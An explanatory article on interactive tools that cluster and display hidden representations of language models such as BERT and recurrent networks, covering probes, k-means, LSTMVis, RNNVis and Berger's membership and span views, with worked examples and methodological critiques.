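# Interactive displays of clustered hidden representations in language models

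## What are hidden representations, and why group and display them?

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text, usually by predicting a missing word or the next one. Inside the network, each word becomes a long list of numbers, called a vector. Researchers call the vectors at the network's internal stages hidden representations because they appear in neither the input text nor the output prediction. Several research groups have built interactive displays that sort nearby vectors into clusters and let people explore what each cluster contains. *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings* (Berger, 2020) describes one such display for the language model BERT. Newer tools let people explore the features of sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rebuild each hidden representation from a few active units.

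### How BERT turns a sentence into vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a language model of the same name, developed at Google. BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It looks up a stored vector for each token, then adds a vector for the token's position and another for whether the token is in the first or second passage, since the input can be a pair of passages. The sum then passes through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of all the tokens in the text, giving some more weight than others. This weighted mixing is called attention.

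A sentence of ten tokens produces ten new vectors at each layer. The version of BERT in Berger's system has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, so those ten tokens produce 120 vectors, or 92,160 numbers. When BERT splits a word into pieces, Berger keeps only the last piece's vector, so each word has one vector per layer.

Berger uses the word "handle" to show why context matters. It is a noun in "She turned the handle" and a verb in "They handle complaints". The stored vector for "handle" is the same in both sentences, and before the first layer the two occurrences differ only in their position. The layers then add information from "turned" and "the" to the noun's vector, and from "they" and "complaints" to the verb's, so the two vectors move apart. A vector that belongs to one occurrence of a word and changes with the sentence around it is called a contextualised embedding. Older systems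 stored a single vector per word, so the noun and the verb had the same one.

BERT's initial training picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the network until it predicts the originals well from the words on both sides. (A second task is to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text.) Nobody gives BERT a definition of a noun, but a good guess for the gap in "They ___ complaints" has to be a verb, so the vectors must contain some trace of the difference between nouns and verbs. Using both sides matters because a model that works strictly from left to right, such as the early GPT models, has only "They" as context when it computes the vector for "handle" in "They handle complaints".

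In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vectors vary across sentences in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences fell from the lower layers to the upper ones. On average, a single fixed vector per word would account for less than 5% of the variation. Ethayarajh corrected these figures because almost any two vectors in the upper layers point in roughly the same direction, which makes raw similarity misleading there.

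Clusters of representations may not correspond to meanings. Ethayarajh found that words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most variable representations, although they hardly have several senses. The variation seems to come from the variety of contexts in which a word appears, and different senses are only one source of that variety.

A word's hidden representation partly reflects the sense in which the word is used. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) averaged the vectors for each labelled sense of a word, then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 out of 100, against 64.8 for always guessing the most common sense. The gain of about six points shows that closeness in this space carries information about meaning, but it is too small for the vectors to be cleanly sorted by meaning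 alone.

BERT became the model usually studied with cluster displays, although it is very small by the standards of 2026, with 110 million adjustable parameters in its 12-layer version. Its makers published the code and the trained model, and a line of research on its internals became known as "BERTology", as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *LayerFlow* (2025), a display tool, still uses BERT for its case studies.

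### Probes and their limits

Before anyone clustered these vectors for display, researchers usually studied them with probes, a method reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). A researcher takes sentences in which people have labelled some property, such as each word's part of speech, runs them through the model, and keeps the vectors from one layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector alone. If the classifier does well on words it was not trained on, the vectors contain information about parts of speech. Barez and colleagues still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

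Berger objects that probes are "confirmatory", meaning they can test for a property only if somebody has already thought of it and labelled a dataset for it. Belinkov makes the same objection and adds that the existing datasets are often limited to English and to certain properties. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) provides a good example of what probes can miss. Standard part-of-speech labels put all cardinal numbers in one class, but clustering BERT's vectors separated decimal numbers in percentages from decimal numbers in sums of money. A probe for numbers could score perfectly without revealing that distinction.

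Berger's other objection is that a powerful probe may learn the property from its training examples instead of reading it from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45, the same number of labels as in the real part-of-speech task. Each word kept its label wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels word by word. On vectors from ELMo, a small linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A larger probe, with a hidden layer of its own, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe did nearly as well on random labels.

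Using a smaller probe partly solves this problem. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the larger probe's internal layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still scored 97.2% on the real task, but its score on the random one dropped to 80.6%. Careful design can therefore limit memorisation, but every probe still needs labels in advance to train on. The objection that probes are confirmatory is thus a better reason to try other methods than the risk of memorisation.

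### Clustering without labels

The alternative is to group the vectors first and then interpret the groups. Berger uses k-means, a common method that is easiest to follow with two numbers per vector instead of 768. Suppose six occurrences of "handle" have the invented vectors below, and a person asks for two clusters.

| Occurrence | Vector | Cluster after round 1 | Cluster after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
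| the door handle | (1, 2) | A | A |
| a broken handle | (2, 1) | A | A |
| the handle of the pan | (3, 3) | B | A |
| they handle complaints | (7, 8) | B | B |
| we can handle it | (8, 9) | B | B |
| please handle with care | (9, 7) | B | B |

The program starts by picking two of the points as provisional centres. Suppose it picks (1, 2) for A and (3, 3) for B, an unlucky choice, since both are nouns. In round 1 every point joins the nearer centre, which puts the pan's handle among the verbs. Each centre then moves to the average of its members, (1.5, 1.5) for A and (6.75, 6.75) for B. In round 2, squaring the difference in each number and adding the results gives the pan's handle a squared distance of 4.5 to A and about 28 to B, so it moves to cluster A. The centres move to (2, 2) and (8, 8), no point changes cluster after that, and the program stops. The procedure is the same with real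 vectors, except that the sum has 768 terms instead of two.

The program has now separated the nouns from the verbs without receiving any labels. But it outputs only the letters A and B, so someone still has to look at each group's members to recognise that A holds nouns.

Different starting points can produce different clusters, so Berger runs the procedure several times and keeps the version whose points lie closest to their centres. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters. Berger uses 50, while Dalvi and colleagues use a method that merges vectors step by step into a tree, then cut the tree into 1,000 clusters. Using fewer clusters can hide a distinction that would show up with more.

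Clusters can be meaningful without matching standard grammatical categories. Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a part-of-speech label if at least nine in ten of its members carried that label. By this standard, only about 30% of the clusters in BERT's final layer matched one. But when three people examined a random sample of 279 clusters, they judged 243 of them meaningful. Many, such as places in Germany or words for land animals, were more specific or unusual than any standard label.

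Clusters can also fail to match the categories a researcher is looking for. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) looked for four categories in fiction (time, space, causality and character) and split the vectors into 12 clusters. Words about characters dominated 11 of them, and neither space nor causality had a cluster of its own. Agreement with the four categories was 0.081, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. The vectors may still contain the information, because k-means treats all 768 numbers in a vector alike and follows whatever differences are largest overall. A probe can learn to weight the few numbers that matter for one property, so clustering is a poor replacement for a probe when the researcher already knows which property to look for.

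Like probing, clustering can reveal information in a vector that the model never uses. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers erased a property such as part of speech from the vectors and measured how much worse the model then predicted words. Properties that a probe could easily detect did not always matter much for prediction. Similarly, a cluster of verbs is evidence about what the vectors contain, but researchers need an intervention like erasure to find out what the model does with that information.

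### Why the clusters need a display

Vectors can be displayed by flattening them onto a page, which is called projection. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points vary most, while UMAP and t-SNE are designed to keep near neighbours together. *Visualizing BERT*, a teaching page, applies t-SNE to 15,000 occurrences of the word "values". The verb uses gather in one corner, and the phrase "production values" forms a small separate group. But no flat picture can preserve all the distances among points with 768 numbers each. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives one example in which points that are almost equally far apart appear as two clear groups, and another in which two real groups appear as a shapeless blob. The groups also depend on the method. In a case study with *LayerFlow*, UMAP arranged BERT's vectors for "strike" words in three distinct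 groups, while PCA tended to break them into smaller ones around shared neighbouring words. Computing clusters from the full vectors, as Berger does, is safer than picking them out by eye from a projection.

Berger's texts yield between 75,000 and 250,000 vectors, so each of the 50 clusters holds 1,500 to 5,000 occurrences on average. The clusters have no names, and reading through them is slow. Dalvi and colleagues had people label little more than a quarter of their clusters, and only for one of BERT's 12 layers, because of the expense. A plain list of each cluster's words would be quicker to read, but it would leave out the sentences that made the vectors differ.

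Interactive displays deal with this through linked views, which are side-by-side charts of the same data where a selection in one chart changes the others. The usual way to select is brushing. *Brushing Scatterplots* (Becker and Cleveland, 1987) described it for grids of scatterplots, where an analyst moves a rectangle over some points with the mouse and the same points are highlighted in every other plot at once. In a cluster display, a person might brush the words that occur in more than one cluster to see which other clusters share them.

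Such displays often follow the order Shneiderman (1996) recommends in *The Eyes Have It*: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". For clusters, the overview is a chart of all the clusters. Zooming and filtering means picking out one cluster, or one kind of word within it, and hiding the rest. The details are the individual sentences, which appear only when someone asks for them. The rule comes from design experience, not from an experiment. Shneiderman rediscovered it in one project after another, and called it only a starting point. He also conceded that a visitor who already knows a city's name may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map. Similarly, someone who only wants to know whether BERT's vectors encode past tense should train a probe instead of exploring clusters.

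A list of the words in a cluster can be ambiguous, so readers also need to see the sentences the words came from. For example, "handle", "watch" and "place" could be a cluster of nouns or a cluster of verbs, and the list would look the same. Reading a dozen of the sentences will usually show which it is.

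## How did earlier tools display the hidden units of recurrent networks?

Before BERT, researchers often built language models as recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a single list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates after every word. Each position in the list is a hidden unit. In the simplest version, the update is:

new state = tanh(W × old state + V × word vector)

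W and V are tables of weights that the network learns in training, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. After "They handle", the state depends on the stored vector for "handle" and on the state after "They". The state therefore contains some information about earlier words but, unlike BERT's hidden states, none about later ones.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second list called the cell state. Its gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, control how much of the old cell state to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on to the hidden state. Gated recurrent units (GRUs) work similarly with fewer gates. Recurrence is still used in Mamba language models, which also carry a state from token to token. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends current interpretability methods to that state.

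### LSTMVis: searching for similar passages

Early researchers looked for single units with a recognisable function. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) studied LSTMs that predict text one character at a time and found units that tracked line length, quotation marks and brackets.

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) is an interactive tool for examining sets of units. Its main chart plots each unit's value as a line, with the words of a text along the bottom. The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold, such as 0.3. The tool then picks out the units that stay at or above the threshold for the whole phrase. The user can also require those units to be below the threshold just before or after the phrase. The tool searches the dataset for other passages that activate the same units, ranks them mainly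 by how many units they share with the selection, and lists the top 50.

Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically annotated English. When they selected "a very marked improvement", every match in the example they show was another noun phrase, though the matches began with different words. Selecting "has invited" returned the beginnings of verb phrases. They also recorded which units were on for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the collection. A PCA projection of those patterns separated the two kinds of phrase, which is much better evidence than a few chosen examples that the network distinguishes them.

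The line chart becomes hard to read as networks grow. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that it does not scale to hundreds or thousands of units, and Strobelt and colleagues put the limit for viewing a whole network at about 500 units. Looking at fewer units only partly solves the problem, because Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning in text, apart from a few for quotes, brackets and commas. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, likewise conclude that studies of individual units often fail to explain how a recurrent network behaves overall.

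LSTMVis also needs a phrase to start from. Strobelt and colleagues had tried Shneiderman's order, which starts with an overview, but their projections and summary statistics revealed few patterns in large datasets. Starting from a phrase avoids that problem, but the user must already have some idea of what to look for, a weakness that Berger sees in probes.

### RNNVis: measuring how units respond to words

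Ming and colleagues built RNNVis to give the overview that LSTMVis lacked. In their experiments, a typical word changed almost every unit, and a typical unit responded to many words. They therefore needed to measure how strongly each unit responds to each word, which they could use to group the units and the words.

Their measure is the expected response, the average change in a unit's value when the network reads a given word:

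expected response = sum of the changes at every occurrence of the word ÷ number of occurrences

Using changes makes sense because the hidden state starts at zero, so the changes add up to the final state. When the network classifies a text, each word's change contributes a factor to the score for a class. For LSTMs, Ming and colleagues use changes in the cell state because it holds the longer-term memory.

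The invented numbers below show the calculation for one unit and two words.

| Text up to the word | Unit before | Unit after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man **with** | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| she agreed **with** | −0.20 | 0.40 | +0.60 |
| a box filled **with** | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| she turned the **handle** | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| a broken **handle** | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| they **handle** | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.60 |

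For "with", the changes add up to 1.20, and dividing by three gives an expected response of +0.40. For "handle", they add up to zero, so the expected response is zero. The unit appears not to respond to "handle", although its value changed by at least 0.30 every time, in opposite directions for the noun and the verb. A user could notice the problem in RNNVis's detail view, which plots the spread of a word's responses, but the clustering uses only the averages.

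### Clustering words and units together

The expected responses form a table with a row for each word and a column for each unit. Ming and colleagues treat this table as a two-sided graph, with words on one side and units on the other. Each word is linked to each unit, and the weight of the link is the expected response. They then divide the graph into clusters with spectral co-clustering, a method that *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning* (Dhillon, 2001) developed for clustering documents and their words at the same time.

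The *Biclustering* documentation for the software library scikit-learn describes the steps. The program first scales each entry in the table by its row and column totals, so that very common words or very active units do not dominate. A matrix operation called singular value decomposition then gives every row and column a set of coordinates in the same space, with four coordinates each for ten clusters. Finally, k-means groups the rows and columns together. In RNNVis, this tends to put prepositions in the same cluster as the units that respond strongly to them.

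Each word and each unit belongs to exactly one cluster, and each word cluster has one matching unit cluster. This makes the display tidy but may force pairings that the data do not support. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast*, tested this co-clustering on networks that predict air pollution, where measurements such as wind speed take the place of words. It scored poorly on a standard measure of cluster separation, and they blamed the one-to-one pairing. Clustering the units and the measurements separately, into 10 and 12 clusters, worked better. Their data were not text, but Ming and colleagues also list the quality and speed of co-clustering as a bottleneck in RNNVis.

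RNNVis draws each unit as a small square and packs the squares of a cluster into a rectangle, which Ming and colleagues call a memory chip. The chips are arranged in a column beside word clouds, one for each word cluster, with the most typical words in the largest type. Bands connect the chips to the clouds. A band's width shows the average expected response between the words and units it joins, and its colour shows whether that average is positive (orange) or negative (blue). Clicking on a word recolours every square to show how that unit responds to the word. The layout can handle about 20 clusters containing 2,000 units in total, far more than a line chart can.

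### Following a sentence word by word

The chips and clouds summarise a whole dataset, so RNNVis has another view for single sentences. A user types a sentence, and the tool draws a small bar chart for each word, with one bar per cluster of units. Each bar extends above zero to the cluster's average positive value and below zero to its average negative value. A coloured cap on each end shows what the latest word added or removed, with orange for a shift in the positive direction and blue for a shift in the negative direction.

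A row of sliders above the bars shows how much each cluster kept from the previous word. If a unit falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it has kept 0.6. If it rises to 0.9, it has kept all 0.8, and if it changes sign, it has kept nothing. The tool adds up these amounts for each cluster and divides by the total size of the cluster's current values. For LSTMs and GRUs, it can take the proportion kept directly from the gates.

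Ming and colleagues used this view to compare how a GRU trained to classify restaurant reviews processed two sentences with the same content in a different order. The first was "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful", while the second began with the complaint and put the praise after "though". At "though", the network shifted further towards negative sentiment in the first sentence than in the second. It had not yet processed the words after "though", so the difference must come from the words before it. After praise, "though" apparently signalled that criticism would follow.

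### What RNNVis revealed

The first case study used an LSTM with two layers of 200 units, trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank. Ming and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten. One word cloud contained prepositions such as "with", "for", "by" and "as", and another contained modal verbs like "would", "could", "should" and "will". A third mixed adjectives with words like "her" and "its", which also come before nouns. The preposition cloud had strong links to two memory chips, which suggests that one-to-one pairing is too rigid for text as well.

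Nobody had trained the network to recognise parts of speech, so these groups are a real finding. However, Ming and colleagues give no score for how well the clouds match grammatical categories. They argue that the groups reflect how the network updates its memory, and not just similarities among the words' input vectors. This is hard to establish from the display, because the update is calculated from the input vector, so words with similar input vectors will tend to produce similar responses.

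A similar LSTM trained on Shakespeare grouped "hath", "dost" and "art" with "have", "do" and "are". Old and modern versions of a word usually produced similar responses, but "thou" and "you" did not. An expert in classic literature attributed this to usage in Shakespeare's time, when "thou" was singular and informal and "you" was plural and formal.

RNNVis can also show two networks side by side. Ming and colleagues compared a plain recurrent network with an LSTM, each with two layers of 600 units. The plain network's memory chips had much stronger colours, and its bar charts showed much larger changes from word to word. They suggest that the LSTM's smaller updates may help it retain information for longer. This is plausible, since the LSTM's gates exist to protect its cell state, but smaller updates do not seem to be enough to explain why it predicts text better. In their results for a GRU,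 the range of responses was closer to the LSTM's, yet the GRU predicted text little better than the plain network. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 116.4, compared with 119.9 for the plain network and 93.5 for the LSTM.

The most practical result came from the GRU for restaurant reviews, which Ming and colleagues had trained on part of a set of 20,000 Yelp reviews. They labelled reviews with one or two stars negative and those with four or five stars positive. With two clusters, RNNVis produced a positive word cloud, with words like "love" and "awesome", and a negative one, with words like "never" and "not". But "bad" and "worst" were missing, although both appear in the reviews. The expert using the tool suspected that the network handled negative reviews less well than positive ones. The data turned out to contain about three positive reviews for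 every negative one.

Ming and colleagues then balanced the data by repeating examples from the smaller class, and retrained the network. "Bad", "worst" and "rude" now appeared in the negative cloud, and accuracy on the test set rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. All four experts they later interviewed correctly guessed which of the two networks performed better. Counting the labels would also have revealed the imbalance, but the missing words gave a reason to count them. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found a related effect in recurrent networks that sort user requests by purpose. When the training data were unbalanced, the clusters of hidden states for rare purposes became less distinct.

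### Clustering words or clustering occurrences

RNNVis and Berger's system both display clusters, but RNNVis clusters the words in a vocabulary, while Berger's system clusters individual occurrences of words. Each row in RNNVis holds a word's averages over every sentence in which it appears, so "handle" has one place in the display whether it is used as a noun or a verb. Berger's system has one row per occurrence, so the noun and the verb can fall in different clusters. RNNVis also groups the units, which are its columns, while Berger's system uses the 768 numbers in each row only to measure how close two occurrences are.

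Berger blurs this difference by describing RNNVis as a tool that "similarly clusters hidden representations". Berger contrasts RNNVis's focus on specific tasks, such as sentiment analysis, with BERT's general training. But Ming and colleagues also studied networks trained to predict the next word. The more important difference is that their method averages out the sentence context before clustering.

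That average can lose a lot of information. Ethayarajh's finding that a single fixed vector is a poor substitute for a word's many representations also held for ELMo, which is built from LSTMs. Although the finding concerns the representations themselves, not the changes that RNNVis averages, it is a good reason to doubt that one row per word is enough.

*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* describes a display for LSTMs that uses t-SNE to plot the hidden state after every word of every text as a separate point. The colour of each point shows what the network would predict if the text stopped there. The same word can therefore appear in many places, depending on what came before it.

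Keeping occurrences separate leaves many more points to examine, and Berger's clusters give no information about individual units. RNNVis is more useful for learning which parts of a network respond to prepositions, but finding out whether the network represents "handle" differently as a noun and as a verb requires clustering individual occurrences.

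## How does a display show what one cluster contains?

Berger's system summarises each cluster in two charts. The membership view shows how much the cluster's words also appear in other clusters, and the span view shows how often its words appear next to each other. Both charts count cluster labels, so the quality of the clustering limits how reliable they can be.

### From a book to 50 clusters

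A user picks one of BERT's 12 layers, which supplies one vector per word. When BERT splits a word into pieces, as with "disillusioned", Berger uses the vector for the last piece, "ioned". *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters* (Thompson and Mimno, 2020) clustered BERT's vectors to find topics in text collections and averaged the vectors for a word's pieces, as did Dalvi and colleagues. Berger's choice is reasonable because attention gives the last piece information about the others, but it may give word endings more weight. Berger does not compare the two methods.

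The k-means program then gives each vector one of 50 labels. It looks for centres that make the following quantity as small as possible, as von Luxburg (2010) defines it in *Clustering Stability*:

objective = (1/n) × Σ (distance from xᵢ to its nearest centre)²

Here n is the number of vectors, xᵢ is one of them, and Σ means adding over all of them. Berger uses the sum without dividing by n, which gives the same ranking. For the six invented occurrences of "handle" in the earlier table, the sum was 42.5 after round 1, when the pan's handle was still grouped with the verbs, and 8 at the end.

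Each step of k-means lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, but the program can stop at a grouping that is not the best one available. Berger runs it several times and also adapts k-means++, a standard scheme that favours starting points far from those already picked. The adapted version limits the starting points to unique words. Berger gives no reason for the limit, but without it, common words would probably supply several of the starting points. In *Moby Dick*, one of the books Berger loaded into the system, commas and "the" make up about 12% of tokens, according to the counts in NLTK's *Language Processing and Python*, so fifty starting points picked purely at random would include about six of them.

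Speed is a good reason to use k-means on 75,000 to 250,000 vectors. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) report in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* that k-means clustered 500,000 vectors from a newer language model in about seven minutes. Hierarchical clustering, the tree-building method that Dalvi and colleagues use, took about three and a half hours for 100,000 vectors. It needed 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 and failed somewhere above that number. Yu and colleagues warn that k-means may produce less coherent groups, although it did better than hierarchical clustering in some of their comparisons.

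Berger reports that the clusters are stable, partly because there are so many vectors, and cites von Luxburg's review, which supports this less than the citation suggests. Von Luxburg explains that an ideal k-means, one that always finds the lowest possible value of its objective, would return the same clusters almost every time given enough data, whether the number of clusters was right or wrong. This kind of stability would therefore not be evidence that 50 is a good number. In practice, k-means can also produce quite different groupings from different starting points, even with more vectors. Keeping the best of several runs helps, but Berger does not report how much the clusters differed between runs.

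### Three tasks in place of three families of probes

Berger designed the display around three tasks, each of which generalises a family of probes.

| Task | Where the user looks | Probes it generalises |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how much a cluster's words depend on context | Membership view | Part of speech, word tense, semantic roles (who did what to whom) |
| Judge whether a cluster forms meaningful phrases | Span view | Chunking (cutting a sentence into short phrases), named entities, constituency parsing (how phrases nest) |
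| Find relationships between clusters | Co-occurrence view | Relations between entities, grammatical dependencies, coreference (which words refer to the same thing) |

The views are somewhat less precise than the probes. A probe for tense measures how often a classifier gets the tense right. The membership view can show that some words are divided between two clusters, but the user has to work out that tense is the reason, usually by reading the sentences.

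### How the membership view works

For each word w and cluster l, Berger calculates the membership share, the fraction of the word's occurrences that fall in that cluster:

p(w, l) = c(w, l) ÷ [c(w, 1) + c(w, 2) + … + c(w, 50)]

Here c(w, l) is the number of times w occurs with label l. Suppose "master" occurs ten times in a book about cathedrals. Six occurrences are in a cluster of nouns ("the master of the works") and four are in a cluster of adjectives ("the master mason"). The word's share is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 in the noun cluster, 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 in the adjective cluster, and 0 in the other 48 clusters.

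Each cluster then has a list of shares, one for every word in the book. Berger drops the zeros, which would dominate the plot, and draws the rest as a smooth curve. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, and the height shows how many words have roughly that share. The smoothing method, kernel density estimation, puts a small bump at each word's share and adds them up. "Master" adds a bump at 0.6 to the noun cluster's curve and one at 0.4 to the adjective cluster's.

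A user can brush part of a curve, for example the shares between 0.5 and 0.7 in the noun cluster. The display then draws a purple curve over every other cluster, showing only the selected words. A purple bump at 0.4 in the adjective cluster would show where the remaining occurrences of "master" are. Berger's example is a pair of clusters that both contain past-tense forms, one used as adjectives and the other as verbs. Because the clusters share many words, brushing one would highlight the other.

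Splits like this occur in BERT's vectors. Thompson and Mimno grouped the vectors from a set of Wikipedia articles into 500 clusters and found "land" among the most typical words of two of them. One also contained "arrived", "landing" and "sailed", and the other "property", "estates" and "acre". "Metal" was typical of both a cluster of chemical terms and a cluster of musical genres.

The curve counts each distinct word once, so "the", which occurs 13,721 times in *Moby Dick*, affects a curve's height no more than a word that occurs twice. The share also isn't adjusted for cluster size, unlike exclusivity, a similar measure that Thompson and Mimno use. Exclusivity compares how common the word is within each cluster. If the noun cluster has 6,000 members and the adjective cluster has 1,000, and "master" makes up 0.1% of the nouns and 0.4% of the adjectives, its exclusivity is 0.2 for nouns and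 0.8 for adjectives. The membership share is better for finding where a word's occurrences are, and exclusivity is better for finding words that are typical of a cluster.

### Does a share of 1 mean that context does not matter?

Berger suggests that a curve concentrated at 1 indicates words with "only one meaning, independent of context", and that a more even curve indicates words whose meaning depends on context. The first interpretation has several problems.

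A word that occurs once always has a share of 1, because its only occurrence has to be in some cluster. NLTK counts 19,317 distinct forms in *Moby Dick*, including punctuation marks, and about 9,000 of them occur only once. Nearly half the vocabulary would therefore have a share of 1 even if the program had assigned the labels at random. Berger does not mention a minimum count.

Words that occur a few times have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose each occurrence of a word has a 60% chance of landing in the noun cluster and a 40% chance of landing in the adjective cluster, independently of the others. If the word occurs twice, both occurrences land in the same cluster 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which gives the word a share of 1 even though its cluster varies. With five occurrences this happens about 9% of the time, and with ten, less than 1%. Rare words also create artificial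 peaks elsewhere on the curve, since a word that occurs twice can only have a share of 0.5 or 1.

A minimum count would fix most of this, and other researchers routinely set one. Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five different contexts. Thompson and Mimno removed words found in fewer than five documents, and Dalvi and colleagues removed words that occurred only once. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes a clustering method that drops words with fewer than five occurrences. The method also uses at most 20 occurrences of any word, so that common words do not dominate the clusters.

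Comparing layers partly solves this problem without changing the system. The words that occur once are the same in every layer, so they add the same total number of shares equal to 1. If the curves as a whole move away from 1 between a lower and an upper layer, other words must have caused the change.

Even for a common word, a share of 1 means only that all its vectors are closest to the same cluster centre. The vectors may still differ a lot. "The" and "of" could well have shares near 1, although Ethayarajh found that their vectors are among the most variable. The share also depends on the book. If an author uses "handle" only as a noun, its share may be 1, even though BERT would give the verb a quite different vector. A share well below 1 for a common word is more informative, because it shows that BERT's vectors for the word differ enough to cross a boundary between clusters. Readers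 need the sentence view to judge whether the vectors differ in meaning, grammar or something less interesting.

### How the span view works

The span view starts from the labels in their original order. Berger merges neighbouring words in a sentence into one phrase when they have the same label. Suppose k-means gives the following labels to "The old abbey stands near Glasgow Cathedral".

| Phrase | Cluster | Span length |
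|---|---|---|
| The | A (articles) | 1 |
| old | B (adjectives) | 1 |
| abbey | C (buildings) | 1 |
| stands | D (verbs) | 1 |
| near | E (prepositions) | 1 |
| Glasgow Cathedral | F (names) | 2 |

The seven words form six phrases. The program does the same for every sentence and counts how many phrases of each length each cluster has. It draws the counts as a heatmap, a grid of coloured squares with a row for each cluster and a column for each phrase length, starting at 1. Darker squares mean higher counts. The seven-word sentence adds one to the first column in each of rows A to E and one to the second column in row F. Each cluster has its own small symbol, which marks its row here and its place in the other views. Berger chose symbols because 50 colours would be hard to tell apart.

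The user can brush a range of lengths in one row, such as two words or more, to keep only that cluster's longer phrases. Berger did this with *Moby Dick* and found phrases about time.

Berger's phrases often differ from grammatical phrases. A chunking probe would treat "The old abbey" as a single noun phrase, but the span view breaks it into three, because an article, an adjective and a noun usually belong to different clusters. The view is much better suited to names, dates and other expressions made up of words of one kind. It is also sensitive to small changes in the labels. If "Cathedral" joined "abbey" in the cluster of buildings, the only long phrase in the sentence would disappear.

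### How many long phrases would chance produce?

Some neighbouring words will share a cluster by chance. Suppose a cluster holds a fraction q of all the words in a text, and the words are in random order. Each word in the cluster is then followed by another from the same cluster with probability q, so about a fraction q of the cluster's phrases are longer than one word, and about q² are longer than two. The true figures are slightly lower because phrases stop at the end of a sentence. In a text of 100,000 words, this gives the following counts.

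| Fraction of all words (q) | Words in cluster | Phrases | Two words or more | Three words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,960 | 39 | about 1 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90 |

With 50 clusters, the average one holds 2% of the words. The larger cluster has five times as many words, but by chance alone it would have about 23 times as many multi-word phrases. Because the heatmap shows raw counts, a large cluster with 900 multi-word phrases would look darker than a small one with 300, even though 900 is exactly the number expected by chance for the large cluster and 300 is nearly eight times the number expected for the small one. Dividing each count by its chance value would correct this, but Berger's display does not do so.

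This baseline is easy to beat, because English words are never in random order. A cluster of nouns should have more long phrases than expected by chance, since nouns often follow nouns, as in "stone tower", while a cluster of articles should have fewer, since "the" hardly ever follows "the". A plain list of nouns would produce the same effect without BERT's use of context. A stricter test would compare the chosen layer with clusters of BERT's stored word vectors, which contain no context. Users can come close to this by switching to the first layer, which Berger describes as mostly free of context. Phrases that appear only in higher layers are more likely to depend on the surrounding sentence.

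### Could words from one sentence simply resemble each other?

Neighbouring words might also share a cluster because all the vectors in a sentence resemble each other, whether or not the words form a phrase. Ethayarajh measured this resemblance in 500 sentences by averaging each sentence's word vectors, taking each word's cosine similarity to that average, and subtracting the typical similarity between two random words. In ELMo and BERT, the score was above 0.20 in all but one layer. BERT's scores mostly fell towards the upper layers but stayed above zero. GPT-2's scores were close to zero in most layers.

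This method probably exaggerates the effect because it compares a word with an average that includes the word itself, while the baseline compares two separate words. If any two vectors had a similarity of 0.4, whether or not they came from the same sentence, each word in a ten-word sentence would have a similarity of about 0.68 to the sentence's average (assuming equally long vectors). Subtracting 0.4 would leave 0.28, even though words from the same sentence were no more similar than words from different sentences. The low scores for GPT-2 suggest that the bias is not always this large. BERT may well have a real sentence effect, but Ethayarajh's figures don't measure its size reliably.

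BERT's input vectors are another possible source of resemblance. *What do you mean, BERT?* (2019) shows that the vector marking a word as part of the first or second passage shifts the output for all the words of that passage in one direction. This should not matter for Berger, who describes passing one sentence at a time through the model, so every word gets the same marker.

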